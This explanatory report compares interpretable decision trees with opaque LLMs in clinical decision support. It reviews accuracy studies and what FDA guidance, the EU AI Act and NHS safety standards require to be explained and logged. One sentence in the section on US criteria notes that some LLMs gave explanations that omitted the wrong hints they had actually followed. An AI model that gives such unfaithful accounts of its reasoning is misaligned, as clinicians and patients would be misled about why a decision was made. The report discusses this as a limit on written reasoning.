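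Xu and colleagues emphasize F1, which makes MHL look better. On these test sets, a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.667. MHL's F1 on depression was below that at every sample size. Of the seven LLM configurations they tried, GPT-5.5 produced the rules with the highest F1 on depression, 0.664, but those rules wrongly flagged 81% of the people without depression.

MHL also held up better when nearly all or nearly none of the training patients had the outcome. In those cases, most of the other methods predicted the same result for almost everyone. But the researchers fixed those methods' threshold at a probability of 0.5, which a hospital would normally adjust, so this advantage is probably smaller than it looks.

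### What a capable black box can do

The best argument for opaque LLMs is that they can handle a patient whose problem nobody has yet defined, whereas prediction models answer one question defined in advance. The most striking evidence comes from a 2026 paper in *Science*, in which Peter Brodeur and other researchers tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on a range of tasks that doctors use to teach and assess clinical reasoning.

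The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its written reasoning about simpler cases earned a perfect score 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 out of 80 for experienced doctors. The researchers also tested it on real cases from a Boston emergency department. With only the information available at triage, the model identified the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, while two experienced doctors did so in roughly half. The doctors who scored the answers didn't know which came from the model.

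London's argument is strongest in emergency departments. No decision tree covers everyone who walks in, so a rule that allowed only readable tools would leave these patients with the less accurate option. If the same difference at triage appeared in practice, doctors would consider the right diagnosis earlier for more than ten in every 100 patients. Models have also improved a lot since 2024.

The study compared the model with doctors, so it doesn't show how a transparent tool would have done. The model's answers also didn't affect anyone's care. A model can list the correct diagnosis and still recommend the wrong disposition, as ChatGPT Health's answers about asthma showed. These limitations are reasons to test such a model in practice and keep good records of what it does, but they don't justify refusing to use it.

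A hospital could also run a decision tree for the emergencies that guidelines describe well and use an LLM for a second opinion on every case, with a clinician deciding whenever the two disagree. The log would show which system flagged a case.

### Patients whom the guideline doesn't fit

Most guidelines cover a single disease, but many patients have several. Karen Barnett and colleagues found in 2012 that 23% of about 1.75 million people in Scotland had at least two long-term conditions, including most of those aged 65 and over.

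In 2005, Cynthia Boyd and others applied every relevant guideline to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis, arthritis and chronic lung disease. She would have to take 12 drugs in 19 doses a day, and some of the recommendations would conflict. A decision tree built from any one of those guidelines could therefore produce a flawless log while recommending a bad treatment plan for her.

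Software can refer some of these patients to a clinician. The simplest way is to start the tree by checking whether the guideline applies, such as whether the patient is pregnant, has kidney disease or takes a blood thinner. Developers could also run the trees for all of a patient's conditions and stop if one recommends a drug that another forbids. A rule engine can detect such conflicts reliably if someone has coded both rules.

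Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have several diseases, and that a decision tree gets 30% of them wrong but only 5% of the rest, making 100 errors in total. If opening questions refer 160 of the 200 to clinicians, but also 80 of the other 800, clinicians see 240 patients and the tree makes 48 errors on those who remain. If the clinicians get 10% of their patients wrong, they add 24 errors, for a total of 72. Referral therefore prevents 28 errors but requires 240 consultations.

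A decision tree can identify patients it doesn't suit only if somebody thought to ask about what makes them different. In NHS Pathways, for example, a call handler has to notice that a caller needs the route for people with discharge instructions. A patient with an unusual combination of diseases may answer "no" to every opening question and be treated as a typical patient. An LLM that reads her whole record might detect the problem, so checking whether the guideline fits the patient could be a good use of a black box. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary consultation, and a miss would leave her no worse off than with the tree alone.

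### What a requirement could demand

Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would let companies sell black boxes but require the companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The ban depends on what counts as equal accuracy. If exactly one of two models is right for 10% of patients, a test on 500 patients can measure the difference in their accuracy only to within about three percentage points, so a vendor and a critic could disagree about whether a two-point advantage is real or noise. The ban would also be hard to apply to tools like TRACE, which combine readable rules with an opaque reader. Rudin herself warns that applying the ban too broadly could drive companies away from work that would benefit society.

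Some ethicists think the explainability requirement should depend on the situation. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of the published arguments, describes a group of papers that tie the need for explanation to how much is at stake and how much the tool decides on its own. Several also argue that a large benefit, or the lack of any alternative, can justify using an opaque tool. By that standard, a clinic with no specialist within reach has more reason to accept such a tool than a teaching hospital does.

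The reporting rule is less demanding and would produce evidence that is now missing. A company would have to build a serious interpretable alternative or risk having someone else publish a better one. Developers of transparent tools should also have to report how a strong black-box model performs on their test cases. The CPGPrompt study doesn't include this comparison, but the TRACE study does, and the four extra missed emergencies are known only because of it.

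## What regulators require to be explained and logged

In the United States, a tool can be exempt from medical device regulation partly because a doctor can check the reasons for its advice. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that a device is safe and effective before a company sells it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

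### The four criteria

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria:

1. **Inputs:** it doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. **Information:** it displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
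3. **Recommendations:** it supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review:** it is intended to let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but the scan itself doesn't. Decision2Care, which takes reports as input, could therefore meet the criterion on inputs, while the COVID-19 models that analyze chest X-rays could not. A single blood glucose result is also acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous monitor isn't, because it counts as a pattern.

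To meet the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the purpose, the intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. FDA also recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including whose data they used and how well it performed. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer can meet the criterion in another way.

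One of FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its labeling describes its purpose and users. It still counts as a device because the doctor can't see which parts of the record it considered, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The criterion does not require the software to store its explanations. A tool could show a doctor a full explanation, delete it when she closes the window, and still meet the criterion.

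### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

FDA's 2022 guidance drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under it, software failed the criterion on recommendations if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected text on January 29.

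A specific output or directive still fails that criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. This protection is weaker than an exemption, because the software is still legally a device and the agency could change its policy. The policy covers, for example, software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to either conservative care or a spine surgeon. It doesn't cover software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

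Even after its January revisions, FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The January 6 text removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed a separate criterion on recommendations. National Law Review pointed out that one such passage remained, and the January 29 version deleted leftover references.

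In the examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can benefit from the new policy, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours can't. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device, and so is software that looks for a possible heart attack in electrocardiogram reports and cardiac enzyme results, even though both inputs are medical information that a doctor could read herself. For emergency triage tools, the main effect of the revision was to change which criterion they fail.

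### Three designs under the US criteria

Suppose a doctor uses an LLM that suggests long-term treatment for high blood pressure and explains each suggestion in a paragraph. That explanation alone wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't describe how the vendor built and tested the tool. The vendor could include that information in the labeling.

It is less clear whether the paragraph gives the basis for the recommendation. A good paragraph does if "basis" means a medical justification that the doctor can check against the record and a guideline. But if it means the factors that influenced the output, the paragraph may leave some out, as ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations did when the models followed wrong hints. FDA's mammogram example favors this second, stricter reading, since FDA objected partly because the doctor couldn't see the key variables. However, the guidance doesn't tell developers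 to test whether an explanation is faithful, so a vendor could probably rely on written reasoning that nobody has tested.

A logged guideline tree fits the criterion better. In an example about kidney failure, FDA accepts software that names the guideline, shows how the patient's data match its criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. The chest-pain log includes much of this information, and a doctor could see from "none found" at node 3 that something was missing. ALLMTS would have to change because it records an unmentioned symptom as a "no". The vendor of any such tree would also have to describe how accurately the LLM reads notes, since the readable rules don't show that.

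A decision tree used for emergency triage wouldn't be exempt, even with a perfect log. CPGPrompt's back pain tree might qualify for the exemption if a vendor limited it to chronic pain. Its headache tree probably wouldn't, because it is used to decide whether a patient with a sudden, severe headache should go to the emergency department.

A chatbot that advises patients can't qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its advice, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals. The tool that told the man with chest tightness to book a routine appointment would be a device if it answered him directly. If a nurse approved each reply, a professional would be using the tool, but it still wouldn't qualify because the decision is urgent. FDA doesn't review every device before sale, since it has separate policies under which it doesn't enforce its requirements for some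 low-risk software.

The US approach lets a reviewable explanation replace the regulator's check on performance. This is reasonable only if professionals who can see a system's reasons catch its errors, and experiments on automation bias give little evidence that they do.

### Facts about the model in US health records

Many hospitals get decision support through their health records software, which a separate federal program certifies. HTI-1, a rule adopted in 2024, required developers of certified software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied. These included the tool's purpose, training data, and known risks, and whether anyone had validated it on outside data. In December 2025, the office that runs the program proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider deregulation.

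A list like this could have helped hospitals ask about outside testing before they installed Epic's first sepsis model. But because the information is the same for every patient, it wouldn't help a reviewer find out why the tool missed sepsis in one of them.

### Which EU deadline applies to medical devices

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act to postpone those duties to two different dates.

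| Why the system is high-risk | Medical example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| It is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment (Annex I) | Diagnostic software that is a medical device | August 2, 2028 |
| It has a use that the Act lists as sensitive (Annex III) | Software that prioritizes patients in an emergency department | December 2, 2027 |

The date for medical devices is therefore August 2, 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most medical devices that use AI need an outside assessment and so are automatically high-risk, although a few simple ones that manufacturers can certify themselves may not be. The European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties wouldn't apply to them directly, but the final amendment moved only machinery.

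Emergency triage is an exception that affects many tools in this field. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that prioritizes emergency patients "without performing clinical assessment" and a chatbot that judges the urgency of mental health crises. Both fall under Annex III, so the earlier date applies.

Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a triage tool that is also a medical device is high-risk by both routes. Its maker should therefore plan for December 2027, the earlier date, although the wording might suggest that a tool that assesses patients clinically has to meet only the later one. The guidelines were a draft and won't be binding, and a tool that sorts a clinic's ordinary messages is a less obvious case than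 one in an emergency department.

Under the draft, if several AI systems work together and one has a listed use, the whole combination may also be high-risk, so a vendor that combines an LLM with rules couldn't avoid the duties by arguing that the LLM only extracts symptoms. Having a clinician review the output doesn't change the classification either. In the United States, by contrast, a tool can fall outside device regulation because a clinician can review the reasons for its output.

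The deadlines also don't cover every tool in use. A high-risk system on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. It isn't clear whether replacing the LLM in a triage tool would count as a significant change, though it can alter the tool's answers more than a new screen design would.

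The AI Act's duties for medical devices may also shrink before they take effect. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those on logging, transparency and oversight. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make medical device rules the main framework for medical AI.

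### What the EU duties require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists the minimum contents of these records for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, but not for medical tools. The list includes the time of each use, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match.

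A log of the chest-pain case might therefore comply even if it omits the answers at each node, the words those answers were based on and the version of the LLM. A vendor could argue that the time, the message and the recommendation are enough for monitoring. A regulator could reply that these aren't enough to identify a recurring fault in how the LLM reads times of onset, and the text doesn't settle the matter.

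Logs must also be kept long enough to be available when someone needs them. The Act requires providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. That would be long enough for the case of the man who had a heart attack two days after writing to his clinic. It would be too short for the lead-test alert that failed unnoticed in Boston, and far too short for the NHS Pathways case, in which a three-year-old boy died in 2022 and his death was still the subject of a coroner's report in 2026.

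Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the accuracy the provider found in testing, the circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of patients. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs. They must include information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that a black box with good test results and careful instructions complies.

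*Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, though the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed that awareness may not be enough. A hospital would have better evidence that its oversight is effective if it measured how often its clinicians reject advice known to be wrong.

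Under *Article 86*, a patient who believes that a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have had legal or similarly significant effects, and the system's use must be listed in Annex III. A patient wrongly ranked as non-urgent by an emergency triage tool could ask for an explanation, but one misdiagnosed by software that is high-risk only as a medical device couldn't use this article, although the harm might be just as serious.

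The hospital could probably answer such a request without knowing how the LLM worked. It could explain that software had ranked the patient as non-urgent, that a nurse had accepted the ranking, and that both had relied on the absence of pain at rest. With the node-by-node log, the hospital could add that the software had failed to account for the time of onset.

### Hazard logs in England

In England, two NHS clinical safety standards cover health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that deploy the software. Manufacturers and deploying organizations must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log and a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

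A hazard log lists the ways the software could harm patients, not the individual decisions it makes. For each hazard, it gives the likely causes, the severity and likelihood, and the controls that reduce the risk. It is much like the failure mode and effects analysis that Noora Health could do for TRACE. For the chest-pain tool, one entry could be "recommends a routine appointment for new chest pain", with "LLM misses the time of onset" as a cause. The control could be a second question about when the pain began.

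The two kinds of log are most useful together. After the man's heart attack, the safety officer would have to decide whether the hazard was more likely than she had thought and whether its controls had failed. The decision path would let her identify node 3 and test a new control there, whereas without it she could only raise her estimate of how likely under-triage is in general.

### Reporting errors after harm

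In the EU, providers must report serious incidents involving high-risk AI, though most reports involving medical devices go through the separate device rules. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death or serious harm to health. That is broad enough to cover a harmful delay caused by under-triage, but an investigator would still have to show that the tool contributed to the delay.

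US device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but software outside the definition of a device is exempt from both this requirement and review before sale. ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, extended its incident reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. This could help fill the reporting gap, but ECRI isn't a regulator and can't compel hospitals to report.

The detail in the record limits what others can learn from a report. If ten hospitals report that a tool under-triaged chest pain, their reports show a pattern. If the hospitals can also report that the tool failed on the question about time of onset, the vendor knows where to start looking.

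### Grading tools by their authority to act

A proposal from November 2026 would grade clinical AI by its authority to act, which is separate from how well it explains itself. The same LLM with the same written reasoning has little authority if it gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses, and much more if it books the appointment or orders the drug itself.

FDA considers the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, and the AI Act requires oversight to match a system's autonomy. Neither defines a scale of autonomy. A scale could help a hospital decide how much to log, because when software acts before anyone has read its reasons, the log may be the only way to find out what happened.

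### Where written reasoning falls short

The table shows what a vendor or hospital would have to provide under each requirement, and whether storing an LLM's written reasoning would be enough to comply. The row for US records certification describes the 2024 rule, without any later changes.

| Requirement | Explanation for the user | Record for investigators | Proof of performance | Is written reasoning enough? |
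|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's independent-review criterion | Yes | No | A description of testing, with no minimum standard | No, the tool also needs labeling |
| FDA device regulation | Labeling | Reports of serious harm | Yes, for devices that FDA reviews | No |
| US records certification | Facts about the model | No | Test results, if available | No |
| AI Act, logging | No | Yes, with few set contents for medical tools | No | No, the system must record events automatically |
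| AI Act, transparency and oversight | Yes, for the deployer | Instructions for using the logs | Accuracy figures | No |
| AI Act, right to an explanation | Yes, for the patient | No | No | Partly, but the hospital must also explain the AI's role |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | No | A log of hazards, not decisions | A safety case | No |
| ECRI's network | No | Reports after an error | No | Not applicable, since reports describe errors |

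Of the regulatory requirements, written reasoning comes closest to meeting the patient's right to an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could also mislead most here, because a patient is less able than a doctor to notice that it omits, for example, the time of symptom onset.

None of these rules expressly requires a developer to show that the recorded reasons produced the decision, or to let a reviewer rerun a case with one answer changed. A hospital that wants a tool to be auditable in these ways has to require it in the contract. For the chest-pain tool, the contract could require the vendor to store every node's answer with the text it was based on, record the versions of the LLM and the tree, and keep old versions available as long as the hospital keeps the patient's record.
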